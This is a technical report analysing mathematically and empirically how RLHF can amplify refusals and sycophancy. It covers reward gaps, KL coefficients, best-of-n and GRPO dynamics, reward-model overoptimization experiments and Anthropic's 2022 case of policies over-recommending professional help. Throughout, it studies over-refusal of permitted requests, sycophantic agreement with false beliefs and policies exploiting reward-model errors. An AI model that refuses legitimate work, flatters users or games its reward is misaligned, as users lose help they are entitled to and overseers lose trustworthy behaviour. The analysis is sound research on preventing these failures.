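Setting $\tau = 1$ would prevent most of the amplification, but it would also weaken the training that developers want. If labelers prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one 90% of the time, the developer wants the policy to be correct much more often than that. As Slocum and colleagues point out, amplifying the majority can also remove random labeling errors, much as a vote does. Amplifying a 55% preference therefore brings the policy closer to what labelers wanted if the other 45% were careless, but loses a reasonable response if refusing and answering were both reasonable.

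### A theorem for any behaviour

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result that does not assume equally spread scores. The theorem covers any behaviour that a tester can score in each response, including sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to endorse a user's belief even when the belief is false. In this paper, $\beta$ is $1/\tau$, whereas Xiao's and Slocum's groups use $\beta$ for $\tau$ itself.

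For refusals, let $g$ be 1 when a response refuses and 0 when it answers. On a given prompt, the change in the refusal rate is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(g,\, e^{r/\tau})}{Z}$$

The new refusal rate is the average of $g\,e^{r/\tau}$ under the starting policy, divided by $Z$, the same policy's average of $e^{r/\tau}$. Subtracting the old rate, which is the average of $g$, leaves the covariance of $g$ and $e^{r/\tau}$ divided by $Z$. The refusal rate therefore rises if refusals have a higher average $e^{r/\tau}$ than answers do.

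Because each response either refuses or answers, the expression simplifies to

$$\text{change in refusal rate} = \frac{q(1-q)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $q$ is the starting refusal rate, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\tau}$ among refusals and among answers. In the 55% example at $\tau = 0.1$, setting $m_0$ to 1 makes $m_1$ equal to 7.4 and $Z$ equal to 1.32. The change is $0.0475 \times 6.4 / 1.32$, or 0.23, which again takes the refusal rate from 5% to 28%.

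The factor $q(1-q)$ is zero when the starting policy always refuses or never does. Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification effectively disappears when the starting policy is confident. This is true for a given multiplier, but a small enough $\tau$ can still raise a very low refusal rate to a high one. In the table, a policy that starts by refusing one prompt in 1,000 ends up refusing 96% of prompts at $\tau = 0.02$.

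A real training run might never get there, because the algorithm learns only from responses that it samples. If it samples 5,000 responses to such prompts, about five will be refusals at first, so it has few chances to learn that refusals score well. If SFT has already taught the policy to refuse nearly every such prompt, reinforcement learning can add almost no refusals.

When optimization is weak, meaning that $\tau$ is large compared with the differences in score, the change is approximately

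$$\frac{q(1-q) \times \text{gap}}{\tau}$$

Refusals then increase whenever they score higher on average than answers, which is the mean-gap condition. For the 55% example, the approximation gives the correct 6% at $\tau = 1$. At $\tau = 0.05$ it gives 24%, while the full formula gives 74%, so it doesn't reliably estimate the size of the effect under strong optimization.

A tester combining several prompts should weight each gap by $q(1-q)$. Prompts the policy refuses half the time then count about five times as much as those it refuses 5% of the time. A large gap on prompts it never refuses has no effect on the weighted average.

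### From the labels to the gap

Shapira and colleagues also prove that if labelers' preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, the reward gap equals the mean log-odds that labelers choose the refusal, across mixed pairs sampled from the starting policy. But refusals could win any share of comparisons short of 100% and still have a negative gap.

Real preferences may not fit the model. For example, labelers might favour A over B and B over C but not A over C, which no set of scores can reproduce. For such cases there is a lower bound:

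$$\text{gap} \ge B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

$B$ is the average log-odds in the labels, and $\varepsilon$ is the average error in the reward model's predicted probabilities on mixed pairs. All true and predicted probabilities must lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$.

This bound is strict for a mild preference. With $B = 0.20$ and probabilities between 10% and 90%, it guarantees a positive gap only if the average error is below 1.8 percentage points. If all probabilities are between 30% and 70%, the limit is 4.2 points. Above these limits the gap may still be positive, but the labels alone don't prove it. Shapira and colleagues constructed a four-response example in which $B$ is +0.32 and the best-fitting reward model has a gap of −0.07.

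Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply the same reasoning to raters under strain. If strain raised the refusal win rate from 50% to 53%, as in the earlier illustration, a 5% refusal rate would rise to 15% at $\tau = 0.1$.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n also optimizes against the reward model, but it leaves the policy's weights alone. It samples $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues show that the refusal rate changes by

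$$n\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(g,\, U^{n-1})$$

where $U$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that score no higher than the given one. Barring ties, this is exact for any $n$, because it describes the sampling procedure directly.

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of responses, so the effect of a gap depends on how much scores vary within each group. If refusals and answers both have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 0.20 means that best-of-16 raises a 5% refusal rate to only about 7%. If scores hardly vary within each group, the same gap places every refusal above every answer, and best-of-16 returns a refusal whenever it samples at least one, which happens 56% of the time. A tester who sees little change under best-of-n therefore can't rule out a larger change under reinforcement learning with a small $\tau$.

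### What the experiments found

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses under a system prompt that told the model to support the user's view and 64 under one that told it to correct mistakes. They then scored all 128 with public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

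Agreeing responses had the higher mean score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and the reward models generally favoured the correction on the rest. This split was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones did not solve the problem.

The researchers divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-$n$ on samples from a separate supervised model. As $n$ increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative one. This partly follows from the design, since they used the same reward model to divide the prompts and select the responses. But they had measured the gap on responses that a different model was instructed to write, so the experiment still shows that the sign of a gap can carry over from one model's responses to another's.

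Evidence about reinforcement learning itself is weaker. A version of the supervised model trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, was more sycophantic than the original. This compares only one pair of models and doesn't show that the reward gap caused the difference.

The two system prompts may also have changed the responses' style. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models might have favoured an encouraging or assertive tone, and they did not control for length or sentiment. A test that used one system prompt to produce refusals and another to produce answers would have the same problem.

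None of the experiments measured refusals. The theorem applies to refusals unchanged, but the 30–40% figure does not, because labelers' preferences about refusing could be quite different from their preferences about agreeing with a user.

### Where the calculation can fail

The proofs linking labels to the gap assume unlimited comparison data. A tester who measures the gap on the reward model itself doesn't need this assumption.

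The odds formula and the covariance theorem also assume that training reaches the exact optimum. Developers may stop well before that, which could leave the refusal rate much closer to its starting value. The optimum may also be unattainable. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the formula at $\tau = 0.02$ describes a policy whose responses score 50 points above the starting average. No model can write such responses, so the outcome would depend on the best refusals and the best answers it can find. The final column of the table is therefore the least realistic.

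A policy that falls short of the optimum is not necessarily less extreme. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that only distinguish valid outputs from invalid ones. It argues that when the model cannot represent the ideal policy, a small KL coefficient pushes training towards producing one valid output almost every time, because that is easy for a network to learn. A stock refusal would be an obvious candidate for that output because it is short and nearly identical across prompts. However, the paper presents this collapse onto one output as a qualitative prediction, and applying it to refusals under a learned reward is a further guess.

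Finally, the formulas treat each prompt separately, but a real policy uses the same weights for all of them. An update that makes refusals more likely on questions about drugs can also make them more likely on questions about Linux processes, even if the reward gap there is zero or negative. In the same way, training on prompts where answers score higher can limit refusals on other prompts. A tester therefore can't use the formulas to predict how far refusals will spread from one kind of prompt to another.

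## Testing whether a low-variance reward favours refusal

One version of the theory holds that the policy learns to refuse partly because the reward for refusing is reliable. An answer can score very well or very badly, but a polite refusal gets about the same acceptable score every time. Bai and colleagues similarly remark that refusing is easy to learn and hard to improve on.

The training objective averages rewards, so a certain 0.5 is worth as much as an even chance of 0 or 1. Once the KL penalty is included, the ideal policy favours the more variable option. The argument that a low-variance reward favours refusal wrongly assumes that the policy is risk-averse, like a gambler who takes a certain $50 over a coin flip for $100.

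### Which variance

Three different quantities could count as low variance: the spread of scores across refusals to one prompt, across prompts, or across labelers.

To measure how much scores vary within one prompt, a tester samples perhaps 50 refusals and 50 answers to the Linux question, scores them all and compares the standard deviations of the two groups. The argument about playing safe depends on this comparison.

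The test should compare reward gaps across prompts rather than raw refusal scores, because the Bradley-Terry formula fixes only the differences between responses to the same prompt. Suppose the average gap is 0.2 in two cases. In the first it is 0.2 on every prompt, and in the second it is +1.2 on half the prompts and −0.8 on the rest. Starting from 5% refusals, with equally spread scores and $\tau = 0.05$, the steady gap leads to 74% refusals on every prompt. The uneven gap leads to nearly 100% on one half and nearly none on the other, or 50% overall. At $\tau = 0.1$, the steady gap leads to only 28%, while the uneven one still leads to 50%. A steady gap therefore spreads refusals evenly over the prompts, as blanket refusal requires, but doesn't always produce more of them.

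A standard reward model gives each response one score, fitted to all labelers' choices together, so information about disagreement between labelers is lost before optimization begins. The refusal has the same win rate whether 55% of labelers always pick it or every labeler picks it 55% of the time, and in both cases it scores 0.20 higher than the alternative. Agreement can still help refusals by raising their score. If 90% of labelers prefer the refusal, the gap is 2.2, but the policy would respond to that higher reward in the same way whatever the labelers' reasons.

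### Steady scores at the ideal optimum

The odds formula in the previous section assumed that refusals and answers have equally spread scores. Suppose instead that both are normally distributed, with standard deviation $s_R$ for refusals and $s_A$ for answers. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the average of $e^{r/\tau}$ is $e^{\mu/\tau + s^2/2\tau^2}$. Dividing the average for refusals by the average for answers gives

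$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \exp\left(\frac{\text{gap}}{\tau} - \frac{s_A^2 - s_R^2}{2\tau^2}\right)$$

When answers vary more than refusals, the second term counts against refusing, and it grows faster than the first as $\tau$ shrinks. With a positive gap, refusals gain only if

$$\tau > \frac{s_A^2 - s_R^2}{2 \times \text{gap}}$$

If the gap is 0.2 and the standard deviations are 0.5 for answers and 0.1 for refusals, the threshold is $0.24/0.4 = 0.6$, at least six times the coefficients developers typically use. At $\tau = 0.1$, the exponent is $2 - 12 = -10$, and the refusal rate falls from 5% to about 0.0002%. No value of $\tau$ raises the rate above 5.4%. If the standard deviations were equal, the same gap would raise it to 28% at $\tau = 0.1$. These figures, like the others in this example, are calculated, not measured on any model.

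Low variance hurts refusal because exponential weighting favours the highest-scoring responses. About one answer in 44 scores above 1.0. At $\tau = 0.1$, a response that scores 1.0 gets about 3,000 times the weight of a refusal that scores 0.2, so the few best answers outweigh everything else. Shapira and colleagues, whose two-class formula compares these same exponential averages, note that for any behaviour, a few rare responses with extremely high scores can dominate the average for their group. The direction of the change can therefore reverse as optimization gets stronger.

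The calculation exaggerates how completely refusals would vanish because, like the extreme cases in the previous section, it assumes scores that the policy cannot reach. At $\tau = 0.1$, the policy's answers would have to score 2.5 on average, five standard deviations above their starting average.

### Steady scores under best-of-n

Best-of-n avoids this problem because it can only choose responses that the policy has written. Suppose that refusals make up a share $q$ of the samples and always get the same score, and that a share $a$ of answers score higher. Best-of-n returns a refusal when it samples at least one and no answer beats it, which has probability

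$$\big(1 - (1-q)a\big)^n - \big((1-q)(1-a)\big)^n$$

The first term is the probability that no sampled answer scores higher than the refusals, and the second removes the cases with no refusal in the sample. The table assumes an initial refusal rate of 5% and normally distributed answer scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. About 34% of answers score higher than a refusal that scores 0.2, but only 2.3% score higher than one that scores 1.0.

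| Samples ($n$) | Refusals always score 0.2 | Refusals always score 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5% | 9.5% |
| 4 | 5.4% | 17% |
| 8 | 1.9% | 29% |
| 16 | 0.1% | 40% |
| 64 | <0.1% | 24% |

When refusals have a fixed score of 0.2, their share rises slightly at $n = 2$ and then falls almost to zero, because a larger sample nearly always contains a better answer. If their scores varied as much as those of answers, with the same average of 0.2, best-of-16 would return a refusal about 9% of the time instead of 0.1%. Raising the fixed score to 1.0 increases the share to 40%. How high refusals score relative to the best answers matters more than how little their scores vary, and even at 1.0 their share starts to fall once the sample is large enough to include a better answer.

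A tester can estimate $a$ by sampling answers to each prompt and measuring the fraction that score above the typical refusal. If a third do, a steady refusal score cannot explain a rise in refusals under heavy best-of-n selection. If almost none do, refusals are near the top of what the policy can achieve, and selection will probably favour them. When $a$ is 2.3%, only one or two of 64 answers typically beat the refusal, so the estimate needs several hundred answers, pooled over similar prompts.

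*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a hand-written reward with the same structure. On ambiguous prompts, a refusal earned 2.0 and any other response earned 0.5, a deliberate incentive to over-refuse. A second version removed this incentive by lowering the score for refusal to −0.2 and keeping the score for other responses at 0.5. Refusals had a fixed behaviour score in both versions, and only its value changed. The second version also gave credit for matching keywords in a reference solution, so comparing models trained on the two rewards would not isolate the effect of the refusal score.

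### What refusing costs in KL

Raising the refusal rate from 5% to 95% moves the policy by at least

$$0.95 \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} + 0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.95} = 2.65 \text{ nats}$$

The penalty is larger if the policy also changes which refusals or answers it gives. With a gap of 0.2, the move raises the average reward by 0.18, which outweighs the penalty when $\tau$ is below about 0.07.

Improving the answers would raise the reward much more than refusing does for the same KL divergence. Shifting a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$ by $\delta$ produces a divergence of $\delta^2/2s^2$ nats, so 2.65 nats could raise the average reward for answers by 2.3 standard deviations, or 1.15 in the running example. That is more than six times the gain from refusing. Refusing would match it only if the gap were about 1.3.

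But the formula accounts only for the distance, and the policy also has to find the better answers. A good reply about Linux processes has little in common with a good reply about drug interactions, and the policy may not be able to write either, but it can refuse both questions in the same words. The argument for expecting refusals is therefore much stronger if it rests on how easily the policy can learn them, which depends on how training works in practice.

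### Learning from few samples

GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. *F-GRPO* (2026) points out that a correct response gets direct credit only if it appears in the group. The probabilities of other correct responses change only indirectly, through updates to the sampled ones.

In the running example, 56% of groups of 16 responses contain at least one refusal, but only 30% contain an answer that scores above 1.0. A response that the policy produces once in 1,000 attempts appears in fewer than 2% of groups. At the ideal optimum, rare excellent answers outweigh refusals with steady rewards, but a short training run may hardly ever sample those answers.

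An algorithm can also settle on a response before it has tried the alternatives. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) shows this with a choice among three actions. Policy-gradient methods usually subtract a baseline from each reward to determine whether an action did well or badly. When the baseline was low, the algorithm kept repeating actions it had already sampled and quickly settled on one, which was sometimes suboptimal. A higher baseline made it more likely to try other actions.

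Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, proved a more general result for a single choice among a fixed list of actions. They compared the standard policy gradient with the natural policy gradient, a variant they describe as the prototype for PPO. With exact gradients, the natural version converges to the best action much faster. When each update uses a sampled action, the standard method still converges to the best action in probability, but the natural version has some chance of settling permanently on any action, including the worst.

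The cause is a feedback loop. The policy computes each action's probability from a number called a logit. When the policy samples an action, the natural update raises that action's logit by the step size times the reward, divided by the action's current probability. With a step size of 0.1 and a reward of 0.5, the logit of an action that has a 5% chance rises by 1.0, which takes its probability to 12.5% in one update. The policy then samples that action more often and reinforces it again. The same reward raises the logit of an action that already has a 95% chance by only 0.05.

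A stock refusal might benefit from this loop even though answers are much more common at first, because long answers rarely recur word for word while the same refusal comes up repeatedly. This extrapolates from a short list of actions to a language model, and none of these papers tested it. Mei and colleagues also assume rewards without noise, which they call a significant limitation. Their proof therefore shows that a policy can get stuck on a bad action even when that action's reward is no more reliable than any other's.

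### Reward variance and learning speed

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied another variance, the spread of scores across the responses the policy is likely to write for a prompt. When it is low, the reward model scores those responses almost alike and learning is slow. They proved that the time needed to gain a given amount of reward is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the average of this variance over the training prompts. They distinguished it from noise in the gradient estimates, which is what reinforcement learning researchers more often mean by variance.

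They tested the result by training Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with several reward models on a common scale. A stronger reward model stood in for human judgment. One reward model ranked every pair of responses correctly but gave the responses similar scores, with a variance of 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the ordinary ones. Pythia improved much more slowly with this model than with less accurate ones. After one pass through the data, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the gain in the stronger model's reward. These correlations come from only a few reward models.

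In the running example, the reward variance across all responses starts at 0.240. The difference between the average rewards for refusals and answers accounts for 0.0019 of this, or under 1%. At first, nearly all the signal distinguishes better answers from worse ones, so low variance among refusals does not particularly push the policy towards them.

Low reward variance could make refusals harder to unlearn. When the model refuses 95% of the time, the variance has fallen to 0.024, a tenth of its initial value. If this is true of every training prompt, Razin's bound on learning time is 2.2 times as long as it was initially. Learning would slow down less with a mixed training set, because ordinary prompts would keep the average variance up.

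GRPO learns by comparing responses within a group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that a group whose responses all receive the same reward therefore provides no training signal. When a policy refuses 99% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 contain only refusals. A learned reward model would still give those refusals slightly different scores, and GRPO would magnify the differences by dividing by the group's standard deviation. From these groups, the policy would learn which wording of the refusal scores best, but not whether answering would score higher.

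### Narrowing to one kind of output

Reinforcement learning can quickly make one kind of output dominant. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on solutions to mathematical problems in three formats, two in code and one in ordinary language. They then trained them further with PPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Within one pass through the training questions, a model with 150 million parameters was writing almost exclusively in one format.

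The model usually settled on the most accurate format, which here means the one with the highest average reward. In one run, it began with 62% of its solutions in one code format and 28% in another, and still ended up using the rarer one. But when Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the common format in the pretraining data, the model settled on that format even though the other was more accurate at the start, and its final performance was worse. So a policy can settle on an inferior kind of output in practice. But with a right-or-wrong reward, a format's average reward determines its variance, so these runs can't separate the effect of a high average from the effect of low variance.

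The KL penalty made some difference. Raising its coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved some ordinary-language solutions, with similar accuracy on a single attempt.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) offers a theory of the narrowing. It groups responses into strategies that training tends to reinforce or suppress together, and proves that, under certain conditions, GRPO and two similar algorithms concentrate on one strategy per prompt. A KL penalty doesn't prevent this if the gap in reward between the best strategy and the next best is large enough relative to the penalty's coefficient. The result gives each strategy a single effective reward, so it supports the view that how high a strategy's reward is matters, but it doesn't address variation within a strategy. It also concerns rewards based on automatic answer checking, and a reward model trained on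 labelers' choices may behave differently.

Two other studies of reasoning models show that training doesn't always converge on one kind of output. *Select and Improve* (2026) varied the mix of two problem types from 50–50 to 90–10. The share of one style of reasoning rose until it matched the share of problems that suited it, and accuracy was nearly perfect. The model had learned which style to use for each problem, so the apparent amplification reflected the mix of prompts. A refusal rate measured on the training data can rise for the same reason if most of the prompts are harmful. *Towards Revealing the Effectiveness of Small-Scale Fine-tuning in R1-style Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a run in which a minority style of short solutions persisted at about 20% after training had stabilized.

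### Why a few words are enough

Refusals are easy to learn partly because the policy only has to change how its responses begin. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave two chat models 330 harmful instructions. Llama 2 7B opened 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma 7B opened 96.7% with "I am unable".

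They then forced the base versions of these models, which had no safety training, to start each reply with a refusal phrase. This cut the Llama base model's rate of harmful responses from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Gemma's rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. The base models had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues.

Qi and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the chat and base models at each token of harmful answers, and found it was much higher in the first few tokens than later. This is relevant to the 2.65-nat minimum, which training reaches exactly if it raises the probability of a refusal opening from 5% to 95% and leaves everything after the opening unchanged. To improve answers, training has to adjust choices throughout hundreds of tokens, differently for each prompt.

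The chat models had been through both SFT and preference training, and the prompts were harmful, so the measurement doesn't show how reinforcement learning affected responses to harmless prompts. A tester who has the checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning can repeat the measurement on harmless prompts. They can also compute the probability of common refusal openings at both checkpoints without sampling responses, which is useful when refusals are too rare to count. Models that reason before replying need more care, because their reasoning may determine whether they refuse before the visible reply begins.

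Training can avoid shallow changes of this kind. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes them as typical of current models, but its training method makes the model assess a request before deciding. The KL divergence between the trained and untrained models was spread over the assessment and peaked near the decision.

These effects aren't specific to reinforcement learning either. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that SFT, RLHF and DPO all produce stronger updates on early tokens, because those tokens influence everything that follows. A refusal learned by imitation can also spread between prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that while models were being fine-tuned to refuse toxic prompts, their probability of refusing normal ones reached about 10% in the early and middle stages. The paper attributes this to the model representing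 the prompts similarly, so that an update on one changes its response to another. That training used no reward model, so if a policy learned to refuse quickly, or in the same few words everywhere, that doesn't show the reward was the cause.

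## Reading a training run for signs of overoptimization

A policy that refuses more often as reinforcement learning continues may be exploiting errors in its reward model, or it may be doing what the labelers wanted. To find out which, researchers score checkpoints (copies of the policy saved during the run) with a second measure of quality and look for a point where that score falls while the training reward keeps rising.

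This test catches errors specific to the reward model, but it misses a preference for refusals if the second measure also favors them, as it likely will when the preference came from the labelers.

### The gold-model experiment

Tracing a whole curve with human labels, the obvious second measure, takes a great many labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of people in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their "gold" standard was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They sampled 100,000 pairs of responses and marked the response that the gold model scored higher in each pair as preferred. They kept 10% of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

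The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

$R$ is the gain over the starting policy. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero, and the whole gain has disappeared where $R$ returns to zero.

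| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| KL at which the gain is gone | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

One caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum score, but by the formula it is the distance at which the maximum occurs. In a reinforcement learning run with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the gold score peaks at 20 nats and returns to its starting level at 148 nats.

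Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, then found that it predicted the results for up to 60,000. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so the check extended the tested range from about 6 nats to 10. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start of training, because its slope is infinite there.

Both formulas describe averages over many prompts, so a tester who inspects only a few prompts could see almost any trend. For example, when the policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the best of ten responses was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100, according to a small proxy, was a sentence about tornadoes that scored −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes and scored 0.55.

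The gold score peaked higher and later with larger proxy reward models. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Increasing the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters barely changed the KL at which the gold score peaked.

#### A gap between the scores is not enough

The gap between the proxy score and the gold score can widen without any overoptimization. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent random noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting responses with high proxy scores then partly selects for high noise, so each extra point of proxy score brings only half a point of gold score, but the gold score still rises. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute falls in the gold score mainly to optimization producing responses unlike those the proxy learned from.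 To identify overoptimization, a tester needs to see the second measure fall, not just rise more slowly than the proxy score.

#### What the KL penalty did

Varying the KL coefficient changed how far the policy moved before it settled, but not the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues compare the effect to stopping the run early. At the same KL, policies trained with a penalty had higher proxy scores, but their gold scores were not measurably higher. They warn that this could depend on their other training settings, and they set the penalty to zero in their other experiments.

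Total KL is also a poor way to detect a rise in refusals. Gao and colleagues point out that a very small, well-targeted change can alter a policy's behaviour substantially while adding little KL. Refusal is such a change, since going from 5% refusals to 100% on a prompt takes only 3.0 nats. If one training prompt in 20 is affected, the average over all prompts rises by 0.15 nats, which is too little to notice in a run that reaches 20.

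Nor can a tester compare KL figures from different methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement.

### What later experiments changed

DPO has no separate reward model, so there is no proxy score to plot. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same decline in DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, at seven settings of the KL coefficient, and asked GPT-4 to compare the summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased, though the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

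When the KL constraint was weak, most runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. A developer who saves a checkpoint only at the end of each pass would miss the peak. Training statistics also could not replace an outside measure. For DPO and SLiC, the policy's win rate had little or no correlation with how accurately its implied rewards ranked pairs of responses.

Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but so did a quadratic in $d$, the form he found for best-of-n. The rise and fall in win rate is therefore better established than its exact shape. A win rate from a model judge could also stay high while refusals become more common, because Pasch found that GPT-4o was much more lenient than users towards refusals that cite harm.

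Developers often retrain the reward model on comparisons between the current policy's responses, to keep it accurate as the policy changes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of this retraining with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies. In the first round, gold scores fell below the starting level beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, they stayed positive at such distances if each round restarted from the SFT model. Training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. The improvement slowed after three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after four.

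Policies that had already overoptimized were hard to correct. When each round started from the previous round's policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

The same approach could fail for refusals in a way this experiment didn't test. If a policy refuses 99% of the time, only about 2% of the pairs sampled from it contain one refusal and one answer, so new labels would rarely compare the two directly. And if the labelers do favour refusals, each round makes the reward model match their preference more accurately.

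The most recent revision concerns the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, argue that with $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\, K)}$$

They treat optimization as picking the best of many random draws using noisy comparisons. The expected maximum of $M$ normal draws grows like $\sqrt{2 \ln M}$, so more data helps, but very slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

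Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square-root-logarithm curve explained 97–99% of the variation in peak gold scores when the labels followed the gold model exactly, and about 95–96% when they included random disagreement. They leave tests with human preferences and with actual policy training to future work.

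Their theory also suggests a KL budget of about $\ln(pM)$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. For 300,000 comparisons, the budget is 12.6 nats if $p$ is 1 and 5.7 nats if $p$ is 0.001. Going from 5% refusals to blanket refusal takes only 3.0 nats, so a run can reach blanket refusal while staying well within either budget.

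A tester could use one of their methods to estimate the refusal rate before training begins. Instead of training a policy, they took 8,192 responses to each prompt from the starting model and weighted each by $e^{r/\tau}$, which approximates the ideal policy. The refusals' share of the total weight would give the estimated refusal rate for any $\tau$. At a small $\tau$, nearly all the weight falls on the few responses with the highest reward, so the estimate depends on whether those happen to be refusals.

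### Why a shared preference does not show

In all these experiments, the gold measure takes the place of the labelers. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their design is that it leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people intended. A tilt toward refusal in the labels is such a mismatch.

When labelers choose refusals over compliant responses 55% of the time, an accurate gold model and an accurate proxy both score refusals 0.20 higher. If optimization raises the refusal rate from 5% to 74%, both average scores rise by $0.69 \times 0.20$, or 0.14. Because the scores rise together, the run looks healthy, even though it got worse throughout by the standard of the developer's policy.

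The way Gao's team labeled pairs makes mild preferences harder to study. If a gold model scored every refusal 0.20 above every answer, they would label the refusal as the winner every time, while a Bradley-Terry labeler would choose it 55% of the time. Simulating a slight preference requires sampling labels from the predicted probabilities, as Aouad and colleagues did in their noisy condition, which changed one-third of their labels.

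Bai and colleagues split their human comparison data in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimized policies against the first model and scored them with the second. The two models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the second gave lower ones. This gap shows that the policies were exploiting peculiarities of the first model. Larger reward models were more robust. But splitting the data doesn't remove a preference that both halves share, and if the full dataset favors caution, each random half will favor it about as strongly. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the two models could fail in the same way.

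Fresh labels from the same people under the same instructions can show where a reward model mispredicts its labelers' preferences, but not where those labelers disagree with the developer. To detect that disagreement, a tester needs labels collected under instructions that follow the developer's policy, or a count of refusals on prompts the model should answer under that policy.

### Anthropic's case of April 2022

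Bai and colleagues also describe the case closest to the theory. Early in their project, many policies gave the same exaggerated responses to every remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had overoptimized for harmlessness and underoptimized for helpfulness.

As evidence, the researchers used a 52-billion-parameter reward model to score the responses in the helpfulness and harmlessness data, which gave a typical range for each. They then tracked the policy's scores on new prompts of both kinds during training. Its harmlessness score ended up in the upper tail of the harmlessness data, where the reward model had been trained on few examples. Its helpfulness score stayed well inside the typical range.

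This is weaker evidence of overoptimization than the diagnosis suggests. The same reward model trained and graded the policy, so the comparison includes no second measure that could have fallen. A score in the upper tail is a reason to suspect that the reward model might be unreliable there, but it doesn't show that the model was wrong. Bai and colleagues also report no refusal rate, and recommending a therapist is not quite a refusal.

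Their explanation is that crowdworkers had picked the more harmful response in each pair, so the policy learned what to avoid but little about what a really good response to a harmful request would look like. Something like "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very high score. The researchers would have preferred what they called a "hostage negotiator", a policy that explained its objection and tried to talk the user out of the plan.

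The KL penalty could have done little to stop this. Elsewhere in the paper, Bai and colleagues give a coefficient of 0.001 and say the penalty may have been unnecessary. At that setting, going from 5% refusals to blanket refusal would add a penalty of only 0.003, so even a tiny positive gap would lead to blanket refusal if training went on long enough. But the early policies may have used different settings.

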